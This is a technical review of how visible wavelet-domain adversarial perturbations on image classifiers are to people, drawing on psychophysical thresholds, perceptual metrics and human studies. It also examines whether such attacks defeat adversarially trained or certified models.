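Engineers who design image compression need to know how large an error in a wavelet coefficient can be before anyone sees it. Watson, Yang and colleagues (1997) measured this with three observers in *Visibility of Wavelet Quantization Noise*. In each trial, the observer saw two grey screens for about a quarter of a second each and chose the one that also contained a wavelet pattern. A program varied the pattern's strength to find the level at which the observer chose correctly 82% of the time. Some patterns came from a single coefficient of the 9/7 wavelet, and others were noise from an 8 by 8 subband of random coefficients.

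The thresholds depended on spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles per degree of the observer's field of view. If the screen shows r pixels per degree, a level j pattern has a frequency f of about r/2ʲ. On a desktop screen at arm's length, r is about 32. For brightness noise, this formula fitted the results:

log Y = log a + k (log f − log(g × f₀))²

Y is the threshold, measured as the largest pixel change in the noise. *Visual Thresholds for Wavelet Quantization Error* (Watson, Yang and colleagues, 1996) gives the constants as a = 0.495, k = 0.466 and f₀ = 0.401. The factor g is 1 for LH and HL, 1.501 for LL and 0.534 for HH. The table gives the resulting thresholds for viewing at arm's length, as the largest pixel change and the largest coefficient change, both in units of 1/255.

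| Level | Cycles per degree | LH or HL, pixels | LH or HL, coefficients | HH, pixels | HH, coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 7.7 | 11.5 | 21.4 | 29.4 |
| 2 | 8 | 3.0 | 7.3 | 7.0 | 14.2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.4 | 6.4 | 2.8 | 9.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 7.1 | 1.4 | 8.9 |

Noise within an L∞ limit of 8/255 can therefore be visible in one subband and invisible in another. On a plain background, diagonal noise at level 1 can reach 21/255 before people see it, while vertical or horizontal noise at level 4 becomes visible at about a tenth of the limit.

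The differences are smaller when measured in coefficients, because the same change to a coefficient alters each pixel it affects more at fine levels than at coarse ones. At levels 2 to 4, changes to LH and HL coefficients become visible at about the same size. Much larger changes can stay invisible only at level 1, especially in its diagonal subband. Papers on adversarial attacks often call high-frequency changes imperceptible, which is much more accurate for level 1 than for the other levels.

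Even level 1 changes become easier to see when someone enlarges the picture. Watson and colleagues repeated each pixel two or four times in each direction and found that the thresholds still depended on the frequency in cycles per degree. If a viewer enlarges a CIFAR-10 image eight times, its level 1 patterns are at 2 cycles per degree, where the LH and HL threshold is 0.8/255 instead of 7.7/255. Thresholds were also about twice as high for red-green changes as for brightness changes, and about four times as high for yellow-blue changes.

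### Why sparse changes can be easier to see

A single pattern needed about 1.9 times the amplitude of the noise before observers saw it, although the noise contained 64 patterns. Watson and colleagues explain this with a rule that adds up the patterns' amplitudes after raising them to a power, typically 3 to 4. Suppose the power is 4 and t is the threshold for one coefficient in a subband. Observers then begin to see the changes cᵢ when

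( Σ (|cᵢ| / t)⁴ )^(1/4) = 1

If a perturbation of L2 norm r changes k coefficients in the subband by equal amounts, each change is r/√k and the left side equals r/(t × k^(1/4)). Spreading the perturbation over 16 times as many coefficients therefore halves its visibility, while concentrating it in fewer coefficients makes it more visible.

For example, a perturbation with a norm of 0.5 on a plain greyscale image viewed at arm's length is 2.3 times the threshold if it is all in one diagonal coefficient at level 1, where t is about 0.22. Spreading it over 29 such coefficients would hide it. The same perturbation is almost 11 times the threshold in a single LH coefficient at level 3, where t is about 0.047. Hiding it there would take about 13,000 coefficients, but the level 3 LH subband of a 224 by 224 image has only 784.

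The perturbation from ZO-BCD, the sparse black-box attack, had an L2 norm of 13.7, and an average run changed at most about 410 coefficients. If the transform were orthonormal, a typical changed coefficient would change by about 0.7, or three times the higher of these thresholds. So the attack's sparsity is not evidence that people would overlook its changes.

### How edges and texture hide a change

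Watson and colleagues measured all these thresholds on a plain grey background, but they note that thresholds rise on a complex background, an effect called masking. To use masking in compression, they suggest allowing larger errors in subbands whose coefficients vary a lot, after weighting that variation by how visible the subband is. Then-recent models of masking implied that detail of almost any orientation could hide a change if the detail was nearby and similarly fine.

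Watermarking software uses masking to decide how strongly to embed a mark. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes a map of the smallest difference a person could notice at each pixel. The map allows larger changes where brightness varies sharply and where the background is dark, and larger changes to blue than to red or green. Watson and colleagues expected thresholds to fall in darker areas under good lighting, so the rule for darkness may depend on viewing conditions. An attacker who multiplies ε by such a map replaces the single limit of the usual L∞ ball with a separate limit for each pixel. Wherever the map exceeds 1, the attacker can make changes larger than ε, which the usual ball forbids.

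The next table shows a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.1 (25.5/255) in three positions on a greyscale image. It uses the 9/7 wavelet, a viewing distance of arm's length, and the visibility thresholds for single patterns on plain grey.

| Position | Largest pixel change | Threshold on plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 25.5/255 | not measured |
| One level 1 LH coefficient, on an edge | 17.1/255 | 14.6/255 |
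| One level 3 LH coefficient, in clear sky | 5.8/255 | 2.7/255 |

The most visible detail change is the one in the sky. It is more than twice its threshold, so people would probably see it, yet it has the smallest L∞ norm of the three changes and is the only one within a limit of 8/255. The fine coefficient change would be just visible on plain grey, but the edge hides it if masking raises the threshold by about 18%. The single-pixel change affects many subbands. In a Haar transform, it changes each level 1 detail coefficient by 12.75/255, which is below the threshold for one such pattern, and the changes at higher levels are smaller still. The eye combines subbands only weakly, so the single-pixel change is probably close to the limit of visibility.

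Some attacks account for masking when searching for a perturbation. *IAP* (2025), a patch attack, adds a penalty that weights each pixel's change by the eye's sensitivity there, so that large changes go where sensitivity is low. By contrast, *T-MLA*, the wavelet attack on image compression, uses a logarithmic rule that changes faint texture more than strong edges, although the edges could hide more. This may be one reason its perturbations reduce visual quality more in smooth images.

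### SSAH: penalising changes to the coarse image

*Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced SSAH, the best-known wavelet attack designed to be hard to see. SSAH combines a loss on the network's internal features, instead of its class scores, with a penalty on changes to the LL subband.

Just before its final layer, a classifier represents an image as a list of features. Luo and colleagues compare two such lists by cosine similarity. Let s be the similarity between the attacked image and its original, and s′ the similarity between the attacked image and the least similar other image in the batch. The attack minimises

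max(0, αs − βs′), where α = max(0, s − m) and β = max(0, 1 + m − s′)

This moves the features away from the original and towards those of the other image. The weights shrink as each similarity approaches its target. With the usual margin m of 0.2, the push away from the original stops once s falls to 0.2, which avoids making the perturbation larger than necessary. The attack does not need to know the correct label.

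To compute the penalty, the program decomposes the image with a one-level Haar transform, sets the three detail subbands to zero and inverts the transform. This replaces every 2 by 2 block with its average. The penalty is λ times the L1 norm of the difference between the averaged original and the averaged attacked image, with λ = 0.1. Raising one LL coefficient by c raises all four pixels of the averaged block by c/2, which adds 2λc to the penalty. Changing a level 1 detail coefficient adds nothing, whether in clear sky or in foliage. The penalty therefore relies on the eye's lower sensitivity to fine patterns but does not account for masking. Luo and colleagues observed the perturbations gathering at edges and in complex textures, but this must come from the feature loss and the classifier's gradients.

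They compared SSAH with the same attack without the penalty (SSA) and with Carlini–Wagner, an older attack that minimises the squared L2 norm plus a term for the class scores. All the attacks were white-box, and the classifiers had no defences. FID, explained below, is lower when two sets of images are more similar.

| Dataset and attack | Success | L2 | L∞ | L2 of the LL change | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
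| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 8.23 |
| CIFAR-10, SSA | 99.96% | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 5.73 |
| CIFAR-10, SSAH | 99.94% | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 5.03 |
| ImageNet, Carlini–Wagner | 99.27% | 1.51 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 12.14 |
| ImageNet, SSA | 98.56% | 2.34 | 0.01 | 1.05 | 4.63 |
| ImageNet, SSAH | 98.01% | 1.81 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 3.90 |

As intended, the penalty reduced the LL subband's share of the squared L2 norm, from about 20% to 0.1% on ImageNet and from about 6% to 1% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, then, the attack mostly changed fine detail even without the penalty. But most of the improvement in FID over Carlini–Wagner came with SSA, before Luo and colleagues added wavelets.

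The comparison also puts Carlini–Wagner at a disadvantage because it sets the attack's confidence to 40. The attack then continues until the wrong class leads by a wide margin, which takes a larger perturbation. With the more usual setting of 0, it would stop as soon as the label changes.

Some of the L2 norms the paper lists for other attacks are impossible under the L∞ limits it gives. A perturbation within 8/255 can have an L2 norm of at most 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image, but the paper lists 1.91 for AutoAttack and 1.90 for the MIM attack at this limit. At the usual ImageNet size, the maximum is 12.2, but the paper lists norms between 26.85 and 91.78 for four attacks at the same limit. The L2 norms for SSAH are consistent with its L∞ values, but the column is not reliable for comparing SSAH with those attacks.

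SSAH's average perturbation is within the usual pixel-norm limits, though the perturbations of individual images may exceed them. On CIFAR-10, its average L∞ norm is 0.02, or about 5/255, against a limit of 8/255, and its average L2 norm is 0.26, about half the limit of 0.5. On ImageNet, the averages are 0.01 and 1.81, against limits of 4/255 and 3. An attack can therefore be hard to see and still be within the range of changes that a pixel-norm defence covers.

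Tests on defended models are consistent with this. Luo and colleagues used SSAH, with the perturbation limited to 8/255, to attack a CIFAR-10 model trained with TRADES. Accuracy fell from 84.92% to about 78.7%, compared with 81.24% under Carlini–Wagner. AutoAttack cuts the accuracy of a TRADES model with the same clean accuracy to about 53% at nearly the same limit, and even WaveTransform does more damage than SSAH. SSAH did better against feature-scattering adversarial training, reducing accuracy from 89.98% to 60.43% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.11% to 4.85% on CIFAR-100, where Carlini–Wagner left 25.04%. The gap on CIFAR-100 suggests that the feature loss exposes weaknesses that a loss on class scores does not. It provides little evidence about the wavelet penalty, which can only restrict the search.

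### Do the usual scores measure visibility?

Luo and colleagues use example images and numerical scores as evidence that people would not notice SSAH's changes. Papers on such attacks most often report SSIM, LPIPS and FID, none of which measures whether people can see the changes.

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two images through their averages μ, variances σ² and covariance σ₁₂:

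SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂) / ( (μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂) )

An SSIM of 1 means that the images are identical. Software normally computes the score in small windows and averages the results, using the constants c₁ = 0.0001 and c₂ = 0.0009 for pixel values between 0 and 1. If random noise changes every pixel by 8/255, SSIM falls to about 0.48 in a window of uniform sky, but only to about 0.99 in a texture with a standard deviation of 0.2. SSIM therefore includes a form of masking. But within a window, fine and coarse noise of the same variance get the same score, and SSIM hardly responds to changes wider than the window. For example, brightening a mid-grey window evenly by 8/255 gives a score of 0.998.

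LPIPS measures the distance between the features that a fixed neural network computes for the two images, using learned weights. A lower value means greater similarity, but different kinds of change can have similar values. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), the attack at 8/255 had an average LPIPS of 0.067 and an SSIM of 0.892. Saving an image as a high-quality JPEG gave an LPIPS of 0.006, and cropping two pixels and resizing gave 0.074. Most people would not notice such a crop without the original beside it, but the paper describes some of the adversarial changes as perceptible on close inspection.

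*RAID* (2025), a dataset for testing detectors of AI-generated images, shows how both scores change with the L∞ limit:

| L∞ limit | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

The paper declines to call any of these perturbations imperceptible, because the scores measure distortion and have no known threshold for visibility.

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the whole set of attacked images with the whole set of originals, rather than each attacked image with its own original. It computes the mean and covariance of an Inception-v3 network's features over each set and measures how far apart the two distributions are. If someone shuffled the originals and presented them as attacked images, FID would be zero. Inception-v3 is also a classifier, so a perturbation that disturbs its features can raise FID whether or not people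 can see it.

Zhang and colleagues proposed another score, normalised disturbance visibility (NDV), along with their wavelet-packet attack. They had noticed that a patch is easier to see than PGD noise or their own perturbations of the same L2 norm. That observation fits the fourth-power rule above, which makes concentrated changes more visible. NDV tries to capture it by dividing the L2 norm by the number of changed values:

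NDV = 1000 × L2 / L0

A lower NDV score is supposed to mean a less visible change. Changing n values by a each gives a score of 1000a/√n, so the score falls as the attacker changes more of the image. On a CIFAR-10 image, changing half of the values by 8/255 gives 0.80, and changing all of them gives 0.57. An attacker can also lower the score by adding noise. Changing one value by 0.5 gives a score of 500, but if every other value also changes by 1/255, the score drops to 0.18. The score therefore understates how visible the changes are when an attack alters nearly every pixel, as the wavelet-packet attack does.

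Which attack appears least visible often depends on the score used. Luo and colleagues also measured a perceptual colour distance on ImageNet, where PerC-AL, an attack designed to minimise it, scored 90.62, SSAH 124.32 and Carlini–Wagner 152.51. PerC-AL did best on this measure even though its L2 norm was the largest of the three. *Anti-I2V* (2026), which perturbs photographs to stop others from turning them into videos, works partly in a colour space modelled on human vision. Its perturbations had the worst SSIM of the six methods compared, 0.80, but the third-best LPIPS. *Anti-I2V* argues that people notice its colour changes less than SSIM implies. This is plausible given the higher thresholds for colour, but confirming it would require human ratings.

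### Attacks that optimise a visibility score

Instead of reporting SSIM afterwards, an attacker can make it part of the objective. Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025) do this in *DASH*, which combines ten existing attacks. In each stage, every attack produces its own version of the image, and DASH takes a weighted average of them. The result becomes the input to the next stage. Over 100 rounds of training, DASH adjusts the weights to minimise

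1.3 × (confidence in the correct class) + (1 − SSIM)

The targets were adversarially trained models from RobustBench. On the CIFAR-10 model Cui2024, DASH succeeded on 99.8% of images with an SSIM of 0.932. Carlini–Wagner also reached 99.8%, with a better SSIM (0.954) but a worse LPIPS (0.0206 against 0.0161). DASH was much stronger when a defence processed the image first. JPEG compression reduced Carlini–Wagner's success rate to 67.7% but left DASH's unchanged. Carlini–Wagner's attack loss stops improving once the label changes, while DASH keeps lowering the model's confidence in the correct class, so DASH's examples are further from the decision boundary.

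Nafi and colleagues deliberately chose SSIM instead of an Lp limit, so their high success rates apply to a larger set of perturbations than the models' pixel budgets allow, and do not show that the models fail within those budgets. The L∞ attacks in the pool have a limit of 7/255, but each stage starts from the previous stage's output, so three stages can in principle move a pixel by 21/255. Carlini–Wagner, also in the pool, has no L∞ limit. On a CIFAR-100 model, success rose from 72.9% with one stage to 100% with two, while SSIM fell from 0.985 to 0.946.

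In its supplement, *DASH* replaces SSIM with LPIPS in the objective. The final LPIPS was slightly worse than with SSIM (0.0155 against 0.0139, where lower is better), so including LPIPS in the objective did not produce the best LPIPS. The balance between the objective's two terms may explain this.

### What people notice

Watson's thresholds give a rough prediction of when people will notice ordinary L∞ noise. If every colour value moves by 8/255 with a random sign, the brightness change at level 3 is about 1.5 times the threshold on a plain background at arm's length. At 4/255 it is about 0.7 times the threshold. People should therefore begin to notice such noise in smooth areas between 4/255 and 8/255, and at slightly smaller changes if the smooth area is large.

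*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports a similar result from a study with 330 participants. After seeing examples with and without perturbations, participants judged whether photographs of birds had been perturbed. They recognised more than 80% of the perturbed images at 8/255 and a majority at 4/255, but did poorly at 1/255 and 2/255. The usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 is thus often visible on larger pictures when people know what to look for.

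Other attacks at the same limit are harder to spot. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants labelled 25 clean images and 25 that an attack on vision-language models had changed. They flagged 42% of the attacked images at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. In a second test, which compared four attacks at 16/255, ten people picked the 20 most perturbed of 40 images. They chose 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the remaining two. All 40 images were perturbed, so these figures rank the attacks and are not detection rates, but they still show that the L∞ norm is a poor guide to visibility.

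Results also depend on what researchers ask, because people can see a change plainly and still not find it suspicious. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020) asked 130 participants whether images looked natural and realistic. They accepted 77.3% of PGD images at 16/255 and 80.7% of images with large changes disguised as natural patterns, such as stains or markings, but only 19.0% of images with an ordinary adversarial patch.

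Changes are harder to hide when the attacked model is robust. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) notes that visible artefacts appear when an attack has to fool robust networks reliably. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested six attacks with no limit on pixel changes against an adversarially trained ImageNet ResNet-50. Three changed colours and three used diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The 346 participants rated images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). An attack counted as imperceptible if its average rating was within 0.2 of that for real images, and all six failed. The closest, AdvPP, averaged −0.52 against 0.59 for real images, but it fooled the model on only 8% of images. NCF fooled it on 92% and averaged −1.69 against 1.03 for real images.

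Fazlija and colleagues also cite earlier research in which automated image-quality scores predicted human perception poorly. That research was on image generators, so the scores may work better for small perturbations in fine detail. These human studies included neither SSAH nor a sparse wavelet attack. People would probably miss SSAH's changes at normal size, because they have small norms and use level 1 detail. They would be more likely to notice ZO-BCD's changes, because it alters coefficients by large amounts.

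## Do wavelet attacks defeat models trained or certified against pixel-bounded noise?

Wavelet attacks mostly do not defeat these models when they stay within the pixel budget that the defender chose. Wavelet and related attacks reach high success rates on defended models mainly by using perturbations outside that budget, which neither the training nor the certificate covers. The clearest exception is from 2019, when low-frequency changes fooled leading ImageNet defences at about the L∞ limit those defences had to withstand. Later tests on better-trained models found no such general weakness.

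### Three cases

Suppose a defender trains or certifies a CIFAR-10 classifier against changes of up to 8/255 in L∞. A wavelet perturbation can stay within that limit, exceed it at some pixels while having a small L2 norm, or be large in both norms. The first three rows of the table give a Haar example of each case, and the last row shows a change that is within the L∞ budget but exceeds the usual L2 budget.

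| Change | L∞ | L2 | Within 8/255 in L∞? | Within 0.5 in L2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level 4 coefficient moves by 0.4 | 6.4/255 | 0.4 | yes | yes |
| One level 1 coefficient moves by 0.4 | 51/255 | 0.4 | no | yes |
| 100 level 1 coefficients of one subband move by 0.4 | 51/255 | 4 | no | no |
| Every pixel value moves by 8/255 | 8/255 | 1.74 | yes | no |

Adversarial training gives no formal guarantee in any of these cases. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, explain why with two bounds. An attack such as PGD finds some harmful perturbation in the ball, so the loss it reaches is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Adversarial training reduces this lower bound, but the worst-case loss may still be higher. Certified training reduces an upper bound instead. If the correct class stays ahead even at the upper bound,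 no perturbation in the ball can change the prediction.

A certificate of this kind applies to a single image, so researchers report the share of test images that are both classified correctly and certified. Computing the exact worst case is NP-hard, so exact verifiers can take exponential time. Faster verifiers compute a looser bound and sometimes fail to certify an image that is safe.

The meaning of a successful attack therefore depends on where its perturbation lies. If a perturbation inside a certified ball changes the prediction, the guarantee has failed because of an error in the proof or the software or, for certificates that rely on random sampling, an unlucky sample. Adversarial training gives no such guarantee, but if a new attack succeeds inside the ball used for training where older attacks failed, the published robust accuracy was too high. A successful attack outside the ball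 shows only that the model's protection doesn't extend that far.

WaveTransform belongs to the first case, and it left adversarially trained models more accurate than ordinary pixel attacks did. So it exposed no overestimate.

### Which wavelet changes does a certificate cover?

Many L∞ certificates rely on interval bound propagation. The verifier starts with an interval from x − ε to x + ε for every pixel and computes, layer by layer, the lowest and highest possible values of each unit in the network. It certifies the image if the lowest possible score of the correct class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class. The starting intervals form a box aligned with the pixel axes, and a wavelet transform rotates those axes. The certificate therefore covers a wavelet perturbation only if it changes no pixel by more than ε.

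Changing a single fine coefficient can break that condition. A change of 0.07 to one level 1 Haar coefficient moves four pixels by 8.9/255 each, even though its L2 norm is only a seventh of the usual L2 budget. A certificate at 8/255 therefore does not guarantee that the model will classify the changed image correctly, though the model may well do so.

L2 certificates behave differently. The best-known method is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, analysed for Gaussian noise. It turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify an image, g adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value many times, runs f on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. Let p be the probability of the most common class and q that of the runner-up. Then no perturbation with an L2 norm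 below

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

can change the answer of g. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the radius is 0.64.

In the proof, the worst classifier f consistent with p and q for a given δ is a linear classifier whose decision boundary is perpendicular to δ, so only the length of δ matters. An orthonormal transform preserves length, so the certificate covers every wavelet perturbation with a coefficient norm below R. Independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every pixel is also independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every orthonormal wavelet coefficient. With a radius of 0.64, an attacker could change one level 1 Haar coefficient by almost 0.64, moving four pixels by up to 82/255, without changing the prediction.

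Cohen and colleagues also prove that this radius cannot be improved without knowing more about f. For any δ longer than R, some classifier with the same p and q gives a smoothed classifier that fails on x + δ, so wavelet sparsity alone does not give a defender a larger radius. In practice, the defender estimates p and q by sampling, so each certificate holds only with a chosen high probability.

The guarantee comes at a cost in accuracy. These were the results on ImageNet, with the best noise level for each radius:

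| L2 radius | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 44% | 12% | 1 |

SSAH, the wavelet attack designed to be hard to see, had an average L2 norm of 1.81 on ImageNet. No SSAH perturbation of that size could succeed against the smoothed classifier on the 19% of images certified at radius 2. The sparse black-box attack ZO-BCD had an average norm of 13.7, far larger than every radius in the table.

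Other L2 certificates need no random noise. If a network's output changes by at most K times the change in its input, a two-class prediction with score f(x) is safe within a radius of |f(x)|/K. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps K at 1 by building the network from orthogonal matrices and other operations that do not increase distances. It scales this design to more than a billion parameters and improves ImageNet certified accuracy by up to 8% at radius 1 over earlier networks of the same kind. An orthonormal wavelet transform is also an orthogonal matrix, so placing one in front of such a network would leave K at 1, and the same radius would apply to wavelet coefficients.

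Certificates also exist for the L1 norm. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares methods that use Laplace or uniform noise to certify L1 radii from 0.5 to 3. The next table shows the largest change to a single Haar coefficient that each type of certificate would cover.

| Level of the coefficient | L∞ radius 8/255 | L2 radius 0.5 | L1 radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
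| 1 | 0.063 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.251 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.502 | 0.5 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 1.004 | 0.5 | 0.031 |

An L∞ certificate is weakest for fine coefficients and an L1 certificate for coarse ones. Only the L2 certificate treats all levels alike.

A defender could certify a model directly against coefficient changes by treating the inverse wavelet transform as an extra first layer and starting from an interval for each coefficient. An existing pixel certificate already covers some of these changes. If every coefficient of a five-level Haar transform changes by at most 2.7/255, no pixel can change by more than 8/255, so a pixel certificate for 8/255 applies. For biorthogonal wavelets, the certified L2 radius in pixels must be divided by √B to get a radius in coefficients, where B is the upper Riesz bound.

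### Small in L2, beyond the L∞ limit

A model trained against perturbations inside the L∞ ball may still resist some outside it. In *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples*, Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2020) measured this on CIFAR-10 by attacking three versions of a wide ResNet with 20-step PGD, using limits of 0.031 in L∞ and 0.83 in L2.

| Training | No attack | L∞ attack | L2 attack |
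|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 85% | 43% | 37% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 85% | 37% | 52% |

L2 PGD produces the same images whether it works on pixels or on orthonormal wavelet coefficients, so the L2 column also shows the results of an unrestricted wavelet attack with the same L2 budget. The model trained against L∞ noise kept 37% accuracy, well below the 52% of the model trained for this budget but far above zero. Araujo and colleagues call the L2 robustness of L∞ training "almost null", but their own table contradicts this.

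The L2 attack had an average L2 norm of 0.83 on both the ordinary and the L∞-trained model, but its average L∞ norm rose from 0.075 on the ordinary model to 0.2 on the L∞-trained one (19/255 to 51/255). So the attack concentrated its change on fewer pixels and moved them further outside the ball that the model had trained on. This fits the finding by Lunk's group that L∞ training concentrates the gradient on a few pixels. Training on both kinds of perturbation improved the lower of the two accuracies in some versions.

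Changing fine wavelet coefficients is a natural way for an attacker to make such changes, since each coefficient affects only a few pixels, but changing single pixels is even more direct. These results are evidence against relying on an L∞ budget alone, for pixel attacks as much as for wavelet attacks.

### Low-frequency attacks on the 2017 defences

Sharma and colleagues at RBC Borealis provided the strongest early evidence that a transform could expose a weakness within an L∞ budget. According to the laboratory's summary, they reasoned that ordinary attack algorithms almost always find high-frequency perturbations, so defences built to stop those perturbations might leave models vulnerable to low-frequency ones.

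Sharma's group tested low-frequency perturbations on the four best defences from a NeurIPS 2017 competition. Each defence processed the image by denoising, random resizing, geometric changes or median smoothing, then passed it to a group of classifiers. For consistency, the researchers put each processing step in front of the same adversarially trained network, EnsAdv. They attacked with MIM, an iterated gradient-sign method with momentum, which helps perturbations transfer to other models. A mask kept only the lowest 128 by 128 DCT frequencies of a 299 by 299 image, about 18% of the total. For attacks that could produce any wrong class, the limit on each pixel's change was 16/255, though some pixels may have slightly exceeded it because the mask was applied last.

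On 1,000 ImageNet images, the restricted attack fooled all four defences much more often than unrestricted MIM did, whether the attacker built the perturbations on EnsAdv itself or on other models. When they were built on EnsAdv, the winning defence, a trained denoiser, added no protection to EnsAdv. Restricting the attack to equally many higher or random frequencies worked less well, so the smaller search alone does not explain the restricted attack's advantage.

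Restricting the attack to low frequencies helped only in some settings. When the attacker had full access to EnsAdv and ten steps to find any wrong class, the restricted attack did no better than unrestricted MIM. The restriction did improve the single-step attack and the attack that had to produce a specific wrong class. The restricted attack was weaker on an undefended network and did not transfer better between undefended networks. Sharma's group concluded that the defences had reduced vulnerability mainly outside the low frequencies. They suggested that adversarial training might rarely have sampled low-frequency perturbations, or that robustness at low frequencies might be harder to achieve.

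Given the later evidence, the first of these explanations is more likely. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* attacked each DCT frequency of adversarially trained ImageNet and TinyImageNet models separately, at a limit of 4/255, and found that the training had improved robustness across the spectrum. Models it trained on only low-frequency perturbations became robust to low-frequency attacks. On CIFAR-10, as noted earlier, low frequencies remain the weak point after adversarial training.

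*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also found that attacks on robust models produce perturbations with more of their content at low frequencies. It attributes this to robust models relying more on low-frequency information in the image. An ordinary pixel attack finds the remaining weaknesses at these frequencies without a transform. The 2019 result is therefore best read as a failure of particular defences and of the attacks researchers had used to test them. It is no longer good evidence that frequency or wavelet attacks get past adversarial training in general.

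The two ImageNet studies also differ on whether low-frequency changes are visible, probably because they used different perturbation budgets. Sharma's group could see the changes at 16/255, while *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* describes them as imperceptible at 4/255 on larger images.

### An ellipsoid in place of the pixel ball

In *Frame the adversary*, Kouni's group built perturbations that transfer between defended models much more often than AutoAttack's. The attack uses Gabor frames, which are related to wavelets. A Gabor frame shifts one window across the image and multiplies it by waves of several frequencies, so its fine and coarse patterns have the same width, whereas wavelet patterns get narrower as they get finer. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about wavelets.

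Let Ψ be the matrix that computes the frame coefficients of a perturbation, and let D be a diagonal matrix with one positive weight per pattern. The perturbation set is

{ δ : δᵀMδ ≤ ε² }, where M = Ψ*DΨ

and Ψ* is the conjugate transpose of Ψ, because the coefficients are complex numbers. This set is an ellipsoid. It is narrow in directions where M is large and wide where M is small. The weights in D are lower for patterns that overlap strongly with the rest of the frame, to stop redundant patterns from dominating the budget.

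If a step along M⁻¹g (g is again the loss gradient) leaves the ellipsoid, the attack replaces the result with the nearest point inside:

δ′ = (I + 2λM)⁻¹δ

M here stands for its real part. The program finds λ by repeatedly halving an interval until δ′ lies on the surface. For an ellipse with half-widths of 0.5 and 2, M has 4 and 0.25 on its diagonal, and ε = 1. The point (1, 3) lies outside this ellipse. Its λ is about 1.07, and the nearest point on the ellipse is (0.10, 1.96). The projection removes 90% of the change in the narrow direction but only 35% in the wide one. Projecting onto an L2 ball would shrink both by the same factor.

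Kouni and colleagues compared this attack with AutoAttack and with F-PGD, a version of PGD that uses the Fourier transform. The table shows the average success rate when perturbations built on one model were tried on another. The limits in the table are the sizes of the L∞ balls that constrained the two baselines. For each limit, the wavelet attack was constrained to an ellipsoid with the same volume as the L∞ ball.

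| Models | L∞ limit | Gabor ellipsoid | AutoAttack | F-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, undefended | 4/255 | 74.5% | 33.6% | 32.8% |
| ImageNet, RobustBench | 4/255 | 63.4% | 30.9% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet, RobustBench | 8/255 | 63.5% | 41.6% | 39.7% |
| CIFAR-100, undefended | 8/255 | 96.5% | 90.1% | 74.2% |
| CIFAR-100, RobustBench | 8/255 | 85.1% | 44.4% | 46.0% |
| CIFAR-100, RobustBench | 16/255 | 83.8% | 64.9% | 58.5% |

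The RobustBench models were adversarially trained, some with other defences as well. The Gabor attack and AutoAttack had almost identical success rates against the models they were built on, so the Gabor attack's advantage is in transferring to other models.

Kouni's group attributes this advantage to a perturbation set whose geometry matches weaknesses that different networks share. F-PGD helps test this explanation because it changes the search coordinates with a frequency transform but keeps the L∞ ball. On the RobustBench models at the lower limits, it transferred only one to two percentage points better than AutoAttack. Changing the coordinates, the step rule and the perturbation set together roughly doubled the transfer rate. The new set probably accounts for much of this increase, but the experiment does not separate its effect from that of the step rule.

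### Does equal volume mean equal strength?

Kouni's group matched the budgets by volume, following Araujo and colleagues. For an image with n values, an L∞ ball of radius ε has the same volume as the ellipsoid if the ellipsoid's limit is η × ε, where

η = √(2n/(πe)) × (πn × det M)^(1/(2n))

The simplest case is M = I, where the ellipsoid is an ordinary L2 ball. On ImageNet, with n = 150,528, η is about 188, and an L∞ limit of 4/255 becomes an L2 radius of about 2.9. On CIFAR-100, with n = 3,072, η is about 27, and a limit of 8/255 becomes a radius of 0.84.

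These radii are close to or above the usual L2 budgets of 3 for ImageNet and 0.5 for CIFAR-10. An attacker with a radius of 2.9 on ImageNet could change eight values by the full brightness range, or about 550 values by 32/255, which is eight times the L∞ limit. Within the L2 ball, only the valid range from 0 to 1 limits a single pixel. Training only in L∞ does not include such perturbations, and an L∞ certificate does not cover them.

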